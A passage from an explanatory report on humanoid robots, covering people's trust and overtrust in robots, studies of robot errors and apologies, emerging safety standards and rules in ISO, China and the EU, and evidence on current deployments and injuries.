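| Using stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Overall | 15 | 18 | 7 | 0 |

The special-purpose robots were most popular for jobs that people can already buy a machine to do. For dressing, cooking and laundry, the alternative to the humanoid was an experimental robot arm, and more people chose the humanoid. Their choices may therefore reflect confidence in familiar products as much as attitudes to the human shape. Small details in the pictures may also have mattered. The cooking arm held a sharp utensil, and one participant found it "a little scary".

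In the second study, with 36 people, 58 per cent preferred a set of special-purpose robots overall and about 36 per cent preferred a humanoid. They felt significantly safer with the special-purpose robot for five of the eight tasks, and did not feel safer with the humanoid for any task. This agrees with the small and uncertain effect on perceived safety in Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch's meta-analysis. Most people still said they would feel safe with the humanoid, but they had been told to assume that both kinds of robot were thoroughly tested and approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, and some gave that as their reason. A humanoid without such approval might score much lower.

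The exception was a picture of the humanoid carrying someone on the stairs. One participant wrote, "I would absolutely not in a million years want this." Others worried that the robot might trip, lean too far back or run out of battery. Those fears are well founded, because if the humanoid fell, the person would fall with it.

People were also more concerned about privacy when the humanoid, rather than the special-purpose robot, helped with dressing, medicines or stairs. One participant compared its blank black face to a security camera. Several others found the humanoid too bulky for simple jobs.

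The participants in the second study also saw photographs of nine real humanoids. Some preferred the robots that looked most human and others preferred those that looked most like machines, so no single face or body is likely to reassure everyone in a hospital ward. Unitree's H1 received the most votes for least preferred, yet ten people named it among their favourites. One person found NEO creepy because it looked like a human dressed as a robot. Some people trusted a robot because they trusted the company that made it, and one marked down Tesla's Optimus because of Elon Musk's politics.

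Like the ergoCub survey, these studies asked people to judge pictures. Radka and colleagues acknowledge that a picture can't show how it feels to share a room with a moving metal object six feet tall. Most participants also didn't need help yet and had to imagine needing it.

The researchers separately asked a panel of six people with disabilities who already use robots at home, and all six said they would not want a humanoid to help them with everyday tasks. One compared it to making a self-driving car by putting a humanoid in the driver's seat. The panel is too small to represent everyone who needs care, but its members were judging from daily experience of relying on a robot.

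## Does that trust match how reliable the robot is?

People who have never used a humanoid may trust it because of its face, its manners or a video they saw, none of which shows how often it fails. They may then overtrust it, which means relying on it more than its reliability justifies. People who overtrust a robot check its work less and stand closer to it, so each mistake is more likely to hurt someone.

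### How extra trust lets failures through

Suppose two hospital robots each deliver 200 trays of medicine a day, and each brings the wrong tray 1 per cent of the time. Nurses are wary of the first robot and check 90 per cent of its trays. They find the second one charming and check only half. If a check always catches a wrong tray, the number that reach patients is

missed failures = deliveries × failure rate × (1 − share checked)

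| Robot | Failure rate | Share checked | Wrong trays reaching patients in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 90% | 6 |
| Charming | 1% | 50% | 30 |
| Charming, with half as many failures | 0.5% | 50% | 15 |

The charming robot would have to fail one-fifth as often as the plain one to do as little harm. The extra trust does save time. At half a minute per check, the nurses spend 90 minutes a day checking the plain robot's trays and 50 minutes checking the charming one's. Saving that time would be worth the added risk if the trays held clean towels, but not if they held heart medicine. The right amount of trust therefore depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how often failures happen.

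*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) adds two terms from research on automation to the idea of calibrated trust. Resolution is whether trust changes when ability does, so a person with poor resolution trusts a robot equally whether it succeeds at 60 or 90 per cent of its grasps. Specificity is whether trust applies to the right function at the right moment. Someone with poor specificity assumes that a robot that grasps reliably will also hand things over safely. This mistake is easy to make with humanoids because one body does many things, and a robot that talks fluently may still have poor balance.

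Experience corrects trust only if failures are common enough to notice. If one handover in a thousand is dangerous, more than a third of people would complete their first thousand without a dangerous one. Pagliarani and colleagues worry most about these people, whose confidence grows over months of uneventful use while the robot's hardware wears. Researchers can't observe this in a study that lasts one afternoon. Supervisors face a similar problem. Nguyen and colleagues report that overseeing more robots can reduce awareness of what each is doing, and that greater automation may encourage complacency.

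### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

Humanlike communication might still be useful if it made people respond more sensibly to a robot's errors. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues tested how people respond when the humanoid Pepper starts to fail (*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, *Science Robotics*, July 2026).

In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with a Pepper robot controlled by a hidden operator. For half of them, the robot made eye contact, gestured, nodded and said "uh-huh" while listening. For the others, it stayed motionless but drew on the same prepared lines. Everyone had two error-free interactions, followed by one in which the robot made mistakes.

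Each interaction began with four minutes of small talk. The participant then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items. The robot argued for one he hadn't chosen. Next, he ranked five paintings, heard the robot's critique and could then revise his ranking. In the last interaction, the robot interrupted him, made irrelevant remarks, asked him to repeat himself and gave illogical reasons for its choices.

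The researchers asked participants about trust after each interaction and used video to count how often they changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. A sensor on the forehead measured activity at the front of the brain. The researchers also took saliva samples at three points to measure oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in social bonding.

| After the errors | Expressive Pepper | Motionless Pepper |
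|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Fell sharply | Fell sharply |
| Influence on decisions | Fell | Fell |
| Did trust predict decisions? | Yes | No |
| Activity in brain areas used to judge other people | Rose | No such rise |
| Oxytocin | Rose, and higher levels went with lower trust | Rose, with no reliable link to trust |

Overall, the errors cut the robot's influence score by more than half, from 0.25 to 0.10, according to Humanoid.guide's *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*. The expressive robot's behaviour did not protect it from this loss. Topoglu and colleagues suggest that people treated its mistakes as bad behaviour by a social partner and the motionless robot's as technical glitches. They interpret the rise in oxytocin as a sign of vigilance, because the men with higher levels during the expressive robot's errors trusted it less.

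The evidence that the expressive robot lost more trust is less clear. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust in the expressive robot fell faster and further. But *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026), by study authors Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, says that errors damaged trust and influence in both versions, and that expressiveness changed how the brain handled the errors. The safer conclusion is that expressiveness tied trust more closely to decisions.

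The robot was giving bad reasons, so its listeners were right to take its advice less often, as calibrated trust requires. But their distrust might spread to things the robot does reliably. A robot's interruptions are poor evidence about its brakes, and a nurse who has lost patience with a rude robot might ignore its correct warning about a spill.

The errors were all social, and none put anyone in danger, so the results may not apply to a robot that drops a load or walks too close. The participants were all men, mostly young, and met only one kind of robot. The analyses linking brain activity to oxytocin, trust and decisions were exploratory, so they suggest a chain of causes but don't confirm it. The errors also came at the end of a long session, when tired participants might have been less willing to reconsider a ranking anyway. Further analyses with a varied order supported the same result,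 but only weakly.

Other experiments have found people more forgiving. *People favour expressive, communicative robots over efficient and effective ones* (2016) describes a humanoid called BERT2 that passed people ingredients for an omelette. The study suggests that people find an expressive robot more satisfying to work with and may trust it more even if it makes mistakes, and that some may even lie to it to avoid hurting its feelings. In another experiment, reported in the World Economic Forum's *We find faulty robots more likeable. This is why* (2017), people noticed a robot's mistakes and still liked it more than a version that made none. Neither result directly contradicts the loss of trust in Pepper, because dropping an ingredient is a different kind of error from interrupting someone with nonsense. But they do show that how much people like a robot doesn't reliably indicate how well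 it works.

### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also rely on a robot after seeing it fail. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known experiment, in which volunteers followed a guide robot to a conference room. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. Once the volunteers were in the conference room, the corridor filled with artificial smoke and an alarm sounded. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in by.

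All 26 people in the main test followed the robot, although half had seen it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. That half was only about 13 people, so the result doesn't rule out up to a fifth of the public refusing. In small follow-up tests, according to Computerworld New Zealand, five people followed the robot after seeing it break down, and two went where it pointed, to a dark room with furniture piled up inside. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself.

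Engadget's *Humans trust this emergency robot more than common sense* (2016) identifies the robot as a customised Pioneer P3-AT, a wheeled research platform. It had lights, two simple pointing arms and the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. People can therefore overtrust a robot that isn't humanoid. The label and lights may have contributed more to that trust than the robot's shape did, because the researchers suspect that people under time pressure treated it as an authority.

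Later experiments have found much weaker obedience. Wagner (2021), who was also on the 2016 team, describes a virtual evacuation in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. Either one robot led people all the way to an exit, or a series of stationary robots directed them there. In some versions, the robot had made a mistake earlier, or a crowd was running the other way.

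| Situation | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed directions from stationary robots |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake and crowd | Under 12% | 3% |

An earlier mistake by the guide robot reduced people's trust in it, but the mistake alone mattered less than what other people were doing. Most people still followed a robot that had misled them if there was no crowd to copy. In a physical test by another group, which Wagner also describes, a robot influenced only about 12 per cent of evacuees.

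The difference may arise because smoke in a real corridor feels more dangerous than a fire on a screen. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that danger may make people more willing to hand responsibility to a robot. But volunteers in a university building may assume that nobody will let them get hurt, which would make following the robot less reckless than it looks. Wagner reports that physical tests of the group's simulation results have had mixed success, and convincing emergencies are hard to stage without frightening people too much. The group has since turned to virtual reality, as *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) explains. The evidence so far shows that people sometimes follow a robot they have good reason to doubt, but not how often they would do so in a real fire.

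People can overtrust a robot when there is no alarm, too. Pagliarani and colleagues describe an experiment in which a visibly faulty home robot asked people to do things that they couldn't undo or that invaded someone's privacy. Participants rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy than a robot that worked properly, but they did as it asked anyway, so their overtrust would not have shown up in a questionnaire alone.

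### What humanlike cues promise

An expectation gap is the difference between what people think a robot can do and what it can actually do. This gap often forms before the robot has done anything, because people judge abilities from appearance quickly and largely automatically. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that people have learned from fiction to see a robot with big eyes and a soft body as kind, and one with an armoured humanoid body as competent. They cite evidence that exposure to fictional robots raises expectations of real ones, and that cuteness makes a robot's face seem more trustworthy.

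People can also trust a robot too little. An industrial arm may regulate its force very precisely, but its appearance doesn't show this, so a worker may avoid it and never find out. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that the two mistakes have different consequences. Underestimating a robot wastes its abilities, while overestimating it can end in a collision. Studies should therefore report the two errors separately. If half the visitors to a ward think a robot needs half a metre less to stop than it does, and the other half think it needs half a metre more, their average error is zero even though the first group is in danger.

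Communication can raise trust even when performance stays the same. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with a small robot called Misty that ran without a hidden operator. One version offered encouragement and help when it inferred that a person was frustrated, while the other mostly answered direct questions. People trusted the responsive version more as long as it could understand their speech well enough, but they were not reliably more accurate with it. In the second puzzle, the robot couldn't see the clues and didn't know the answer, so its reassurance didn't indicate whether a person was on the right track. This was a small pilot study with incomplete random assignment, and participants may have valued the better conversation for its own sake.

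*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra et al., 2023) examines attempts to match people's trust to what a system can do. It describes three studies in which people saw more humanlike systems as more benevolent or trustworthy, but their trust didn't match the systems' abilities any better. It also mentions an experiment in which people's compliance matched a system's reliability more closely as the system became more humanlike. Human-likeness may therefore help in some designs, but not dependably.

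Most of the reviewed studies concern automated driving, military tasks or software that gives advice, so the findings apply only indirectly to a robot that can fall on someone. Only one study used a task that was itself risky, taking apart vehicle batteries. The measures also have weaknesses. One common measure counts how often a person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice, so someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 90 per cent without catching any of its errors.

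### Explanations and warnings

If a robot's appearance misleads people about its reliability, explanations from the robot could help. Most of the studies in the review by Mehrotra and colleagues supported the idea that giving people more information about a system brings their trust closer to its reliability. But in one study, explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, and in another, only some kinds of explanation helped.

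In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) show how an explanation can make people rely more on a robot without giving them a good reason to. In their simulation, the robot first led people in a figure of eight around office cubicles. Then, during an emergency, it pointed one way while a crowd ran the other. Each group of about 60 people saw a different message, and the researchers compared them with people in an earlier experiment who saw no message.

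| The robot's message | Share who followed it |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| An invitation to follow | 22% |
| An invitation "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| An invitation "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| An invitation "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The most persuasive message was misleading, because both exits were equally far away. The empty explanation, "because I am a robot," did slightly better than a plain invitation, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. A much longer explanation persuaded no more people than a short one and delayed their escape by about seven seconds. A robot that can give a fluent reason for anything could make this problem worse.

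Showing uncertainty is more promising, because it can direct attention to the moments when the robot is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the charming delivery robot flags 20 of its 200 trays as doubtful, and these include 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If nurses check every flagged tray and half of the rest, 6 wrong trays reach patients in a month. This matches the result for the plain robot, but takes 110 checks a day instead of 180. If the flags catch only 30 per cent of the wrong trays and the nurses stop checking the others, 42 get through, which is more than with no flags. The display's usefulness therefore depends on how well the robot estimates its own uncertainty, and Mehrotra and colleagues warn that the confidence scores of AI systems are often inaccurate.

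In some driving studies, warnings have helped people match their trust to the car's reliability. In one, alerts about the driving situation cut by about 40 per cent the time drivers spent trusting the car too much or too little. Another used the smell of lemon to signal a fall in the car's reliability and lavender to signal a rise. Making people wait to see a system's advice also reduces overreliance, but in one experiment the people and AI together then did worse than the AI alone.

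### Admitting limits and showing failures

A robot can also state its limits in advance. In *Robot-stated limitations but not intentions promote user assistance* (2016), people were more willing to help a robot that told them what it couldn't do, but telling them its intentions had no such effect. Makers have an obvious commercial reason to oversell their robots, but Pagliarani and colleagues add that low expectations lead to less disappointment than overselling.

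People may need to see a robot's limits to take them seriously. Pagliarani and colleagues propose "capability onboarding", in which new users deliberately test the robot's limits in a first session before using it unsupervised. Drivers of partly automated cars mostly discover the car's limits by watching it fail. Mehrotra and colleagues found some support for such training, since people who learned about a system's shortcomings adjusted their expectations.

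Trainers would have to stage the failures, because a robot that fails once in 100 attempts will get through a session of 20 attempts without a mistake 82 per cent of the time. The evacuation experiments suggest that the staged failure also has to resemble the one that matters. Watching the guide robot get lost on the way to a meeting didn't stop anyone from following it through smoke. For a humanoid in a care home, a useful session might show it failing to detect a dummy behind it, or show how far it travels before it stops.

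### Repairing trust after a failure

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people did construction tasks with a four-legged robot that fetched or counted bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. People regained 44 per cent of their lost trust in the delivery task and 38 per cent in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in how they rated the robot's communication, and their belief in its competence recovered only partly. Because the robot routinely apologised after failing, it's hard to tell how much trust would have returned without the apology.

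An apology without any other change is a safety problem. Suppose nurses who had been checking half of the charming robot's trays start checking 90 per cent after a serious mistake. The robot apologises, and the share they check falls 44 per cent of the way back, to about 72 per cent. If the robot's failure rate hasn't changed, the number of wrong trays reaching patients rises from 6 a month to nearly 17.

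Explaining a failure can have the same effect. In *Trust violations due to error or choice*, a virtual human or robot led people along a route and warned them of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the guide explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly chosen a faster, riskier route. Admitting the error restored every aspect of trust, including belief in the guide's ability, while admitting the choice restored only that belief. People reacted the same way to the virtual human and the robot. A guide that has just missed a hazard has given people a reason to doubt its ability to detect the next one, even though it makes sense to forgive an honest mistake more readily than a gamble with someone's safety.

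An apology is more useful when it comes with a repair or a warning. A nurse would know what to do differently if the robot said, "I brought the wrong tray because I misread the label, so please check the labels until an engineer has seen me." Ayaz and colleagues plan to test whether apologies and acknowledgements can repair trust in expressive robots. The tests should also measure whether people keep checking the robot's work.

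The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that Robinette and colleagues concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning. Since no robot works perfectly, the warning has to be hard to ignore. People who had been told that the guide robot had broken down still followed it when it lit up again. A robot that detects a fault in its navigation should therefore switch off its lights and lower its arms, so that people have nothing to follow. This won't help if the robot mistakes a blocked exit for a clear one, because it won't detect the error and will keep pointing.

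## What do safety standards and current deployments show?

A robot can't warn people about a fault it hasn't detected, so someone has to examine its design before people rely on it. Safety standards set out what the examiner should look for. The standards themselves are voluntary, although laws and contracts may refer to them. The standard that best fits walking humanoids is still a draft, but makers already have large orders for robots meant to work without fences.

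### Which rules apply to which robot?

The answer depends on where the robot works and how it stays upright.

| Robot | Standard | Stage | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arm in a factory | ISO 10218:2025 | Published | Hazards of moving around |
| A self-balancing robot in a factory | ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Homes and places open to the public |
| A service robot in a home or shop | ISO 13482:2014 | Published, with a revision in its approval phase in June 2026 | Little detail on balance in the 2014 edition |

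ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of ISO 10218, covers the industrial robot itself, and the second part covers its installation for a particular job. The revision took nearly eight years and incorporated the separate cobot guidance that had provided the earlier collision limits, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots, consumer products and the lifting of people. It also excludes hazards from the movement of a mobile platform that carries an arm. Read literally, it can cover a factory humanoid's arms but not its walking. Prather and Keller argue more broadly that the specialised robot standards all assume a base that is fixed or stays upright without active balancing, which a walking humanoid lacks.

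An American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08-1, does not exclude legged machines, and it requires robots to stay stable while they travel. But Prather and Keller found that it addresses only one cause of instability, a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. A humanoid could meet that requirement and still fall when its foot slips.

Outside industry, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal-care robots. Prather and Keller report that, for balance, it simply calls for sufficient stability. The revision, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial uses and sets requirements for physical contact with people. It does not cover medical robots.

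ISO's new draft standard for factories is *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1). In June 2026, ISO's committee was reviewing the draft and had given no publication date. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That would put publication around mid-2028 if the wider vote and final approval go to plan.

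The draft applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction an operator alone controls, so it would not cover a humanoid that someone steers entirely by remote control, even in a factory. The draft covers only the robot itself, and ISO plans a separate Part 2 on fitting the robot to a job.

A humanoid that delivers hospital supplies could come under different standards in a staff-only storeroom and in a public corridor, even though it weighs the same in both. ISO has started drafting requirements common to industrial and service robots in ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, which was still a working draft in April 2026.

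### Why the draft depends on balance

The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers any industrial mobile robot with actively controlled stability, whether or not it looks human. ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and may become unstable without power. They include two-legged and four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The draft does not cover a humanoid on a broad, stable wheeled base. ISO has a separate working draft for other industrial mobile robots, which excludes self-balancing ones.

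This division is based on the risk of falling. A headless robot on two wheels can fall over when its power is cut, while a robot with a face and two arms on a heavy cart will stay upright. A rule for robots that look human would impose unnecessary requirements on the cart-mounted robot and miss the two-wheeled one. But a definition based on balance doesn't single out robots whose faces or voices encourage people to trust them too much, so those robots need separate rules, whether or not they can fall.

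### What the IEEE study group recommended

Prather and Keller organise their 2025 study around classification, stability and human interaction. They recommend classifying all robots by what they can do, how they behave and where they work, and placing humanoids within that system. They offer several example scales, including one for what a robot does when someone presses the emergency stop or the power fails.

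At level 0, the robot loses power immediately, and at level 1 it applies brakes. At level 2, it curls up to endanger a smaller area, without checking who is nearby. At level 3, it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state as quickly and safely as it can. At level 4, it always moves so that a failure won't endanger anyone, for instance by holding a pose from which it would collapse away from a person. Digit's kneel would be around level 2 or 3, depending on whether the robot accounts for where the person is. Level 4 would be far more difficult in a crowd, because a robot with people on every side has no safe direction to fall.

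Another scale records why a robot has a human form: to look appealing, to influence how users react, to work in places built for people, or to reproduce human abilities. This would help a buyer, because each reason calls for different evidence. If a maker chose the shape so that the robot can use stairs, the buyer should ask how often it falls on them rather than how much people like its face.

Prather and Keller call stability the critical bottleneck. Standards don't yet share a definition of the word, and a humanoid's balance depends so heavily on its software that a robot that stays upright in one situation may not in another. Testing every combination of just ten floor surfaces, ten loads, ten walking speeds and ten kinds of push would mean covering 10,000 cases. Until there are agreed tests, each manufacturer must prove on its own that its robot is safe enough. They propose that ASTM,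 another standards organisation, should lead on test methods, IEEE on measures of performance and ISO on safety limits.

The study recommends guidance on three aspects of human interaction: physical contact, changes to people's work, and perceived safety. Its ranking of the dangers varies by job. In a warehouse, existing standards can manage most risks, with extra guidance for handovers and crowded aisles. At a reception desk, the physical risk is modest, but visitors may overestimate the robot's abilities or give it private information. Care of elderly and disabled people is among the highest-stakes uses because it combines close physical contact with possible emotional dependence. The cobot rules do not cover helping someone out of bed.

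Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety. Fewer deal with cybersecurity, standards or social effects, and researchers have been slow to take up the key safety standards.

### New rules in China and Europe

In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The guideline defines humanoids partly by their "human-like forms and capabilities", so it would include a humanoid on a stable wheeled base, which ISO 25785-1 leaves out. The draft covers testing, safety, ethics and a system of unique identifiers for robots.

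In December, the ministry went further and proposed mandatory standards. 周 and 张 (2026) report for Xinhua, in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, that one would set ethical requirements for design. A humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot and get a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. It would also need a single control that turns off its emotional mode, and makers could not design it to encourage emotional dependence. These rules address the problem that a definition based on balance misses, but users who are reminded that a machine is a robot still don't learn how reliable its brakes are.

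The ministry also proposed eight other mandatory standards, including ones for electrical and mechanical safety. The consultation, from 3 to 9 December, is about whether to start work on the nine standards, so robots cannot yet pass or fail any of them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the Machinery Directive in January 2027 and has no special category for humanoids. The regulation will apply directly in every member state, whereas each country had to write the directive into its own law. European standards bodies are also preparing their own version of the ISO draft. DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* lists it as a project begun in January 2026. If the EU formally recognises that version, makers will have a simpler way to show that they meet the parts of the law it covers by following it.

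On Novanta's timeline, the ISO standard will come out about a year and a half after the regulation takes effect. In the meantime, a company that sells a walking humanoid in Europe will have to show that the robot is safe, but will have no finished standard for that kind of machine.

### Where humanoids work now

Forecasts of humanoid shipments in 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research projects more than 50,000, according to Robotics & Automation News, while Rachman and colleagues report a forecast of about 82,000. Forecasters may disagree about what counts as a humanoid as well as how many will sell. Koetsier puts the recent growth in shipments at 432 per cent and China's share of the market at 95 per cent. Longer-term forecasts are even less certain. Prather and Keller list estimates of the market in 2032 that range from $2 billion to $77 billion, and they find none of the available estimates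 believable.

Shipment figures don't show how many robots work near people, because a robot may go to a laboratory, a showroom or a fenced work area. Some robots never leave their maker. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, says the company has "well over a thousand" robots on a campus with 700 to 800 staff, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Xinhua reports that China's government has a target of regular deployment in selected settings by the end of 2026, with the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000.

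Agility's Digit has one of the better-documented records in paid work. Claims Journal reports that it operates at nine customer sites, including plants run by the parts maker Schaeffler and by Toyota in Canada. Agility Robotics states that every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers, because the robot's motion and stability still present risks to employees. This puts the deployed Digits at level 0 on Prather and Keller's scale, which runs from full separation at level 0, through trained people at level 2 and untrained people at level 3, to children, patients and other vulnerable people at level 4.

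The barriers limit how many robots a site can use. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Claims Journal that a warehouse can't put 150 robots in separate "10-by-20" enclosures. If he means feet, each enclosure covers about 19 square metres. That is less than half of the clear zone the kneeling humanoid needed in the earlier example, so a robot without walls still needs space around it, although people can use that floor when the robot is somewhere else.

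Digit 5, which Agility designed to work without barriers, is due to ship in 2027. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes extra safety equipment from another company, FORT Robotics. A manager can stop a robot with a handheld pendant, and other equipment can give the robot information that its own sensors can't pick up, which could help at blind corners. The pendant is a weaker protection because the manager has to notice the danger in time.

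Digit 5 is also heavy, at 129 kg for a height of 1.81 m, according to 凤凰网's *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026), which cites the company. Its weight is almost twice the average in Prather and Keller's database. An uncontrolled fall from standing would release about 1,150 J by the earlier rod calculation, compared with 420 J for the robot in that example. Stopping or kneeling in time therefore matters more for Digit 5 than for a lighter machine.

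Agility is aiming for what Wise calls cooperative rather than collaborative safety, so Digit 5 would not be ready to hand someone a tool or steady a patient. Digit 5 would move to level 2 on Prather and Keller's scale, since Agility is starting with trained workers. Claims Journal reports about $300 million in multiyear orders for Digit, but Agility's 2025 revenue was about $1.8 million, so most of those orders have yet to become revenue.

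Gene.01 is at an earlier stage. Generative Bionics plans to start testing it with the shipbuilder Fincantieri in a working shipyard in the first quarter of 2027, and expects a commercial launch between 2028 and 2030, according to Robotics & Automation News. Shipyard conditions will place heavy demands on the robot's skin and balance. If the robot welds there, its safety will also depend on how engineers control the heat, sparks and tools. ISO leaves problems of this kind to the separate standards on installation.

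Home robots face the least predictable people. In September 2026, Figure reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56 per cent, in 30 homes where they had not trained. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that nobody has independently tested Figure's home demonstrations. The success rate is also a poor measure of safety, because it doesn't distinguish a robot that stalls harmlessly from one that drops a knife. Adcock hopes that a Figure robot will manage several hours of chores in any home by about May 2027, but says the company will sell to consumers only once it has proved the robot safe and reliable.

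Most of what makers have announced about these robots describes design goals. Agility's and Claims Journal's accounts of Digit 5 don't report that an outside body has certified the robot to a named standard. They also give no measurements, such as the longest distance the robot takes to stop with its heaviest load. No maker can have a humanoid certified to the final ISO 25785-1 standard, because it doesn't exist yet. A maker can have a part certified, such as the safety computer, but that wouldn't show that the robot can stay upright.

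### Injuries, a lawsuit and the missing hours

Public evidence about injuries is fragmentary, and includes Wen's collection of risky events. Agility Robotics mentions demonstrations in which robots bumped into or struck people, and concludes that the companies responsible had not made safety a priority. Agility doesn't name the cases, and it competes with those companies.

Official records would miss many events of this kind. American employers must report deaths, hospital admissions, amputations and lost eyes to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They don't have to report a robot that falls where someone was standing a moment before, and the agency doesn't cover injuries to families at home.

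The lawsuit against Figure could make more evidence public. Gruendel, the former head of product safety, alleges that the company dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it will discredit his allegations in court. By 6 December 2026, more than a year after he sued, no trial had tested any of the claims, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. Even a verdict might not settle whether the robots are dangerous, because a court can decide why Figure dismissed him without deciding how safe its robots are. Engineers would learn more from the impact measurements than from a verdict, if the measurements and the test conditions became public.

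A low number of reported injuries is reassuring only if people have spent a lot of time within the robots' reach. Agility's robots did their 65,000 hours of operation behind barriers. If people were within reach for 1 per cent of that time, for maintenance or to clear a fault, that would be 650 hours of exposure. By the earlier rule for failure-free tests, 650 hours without an injury would show only that the robots injure people less often than about once every 220 hours of exposure.

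A fleet far too dangerous for anyone to accept could easily have no recorded injuries in these conditions. If its robots injured someone once in every 5,000 hours near people, it would still have an 88 per cent chance of getting through 650 hours without an injury. If the owner then removed the barriers and people were within reach half the time, the same robots would injure six or seven people over the next 65,000 hours of operation.

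Judging how safe humanoids are requires knowing how many hours they spend near people, not just how many robots have shipped. Ten thousand humanoids in fenced cells may spend less time near people than a hundred in care homes. It also matters who those people are, since safe operation beside a trained technician is poor evidence of safety beside a toddler.

Makers could usefully publish how often their robots fall before the robots work outside fences. A fence does little to keep a robot upright, so hours worked behind one count fully toward estimating its fall rate. If a robot falls once every 1,000 hours, and someone will be within range of a fall for a tenth of its working time, a buyer should expect a fall near a person about once every 10,000 hours. Such falls could be more frequent, because people also bump into robots and step in front of them.
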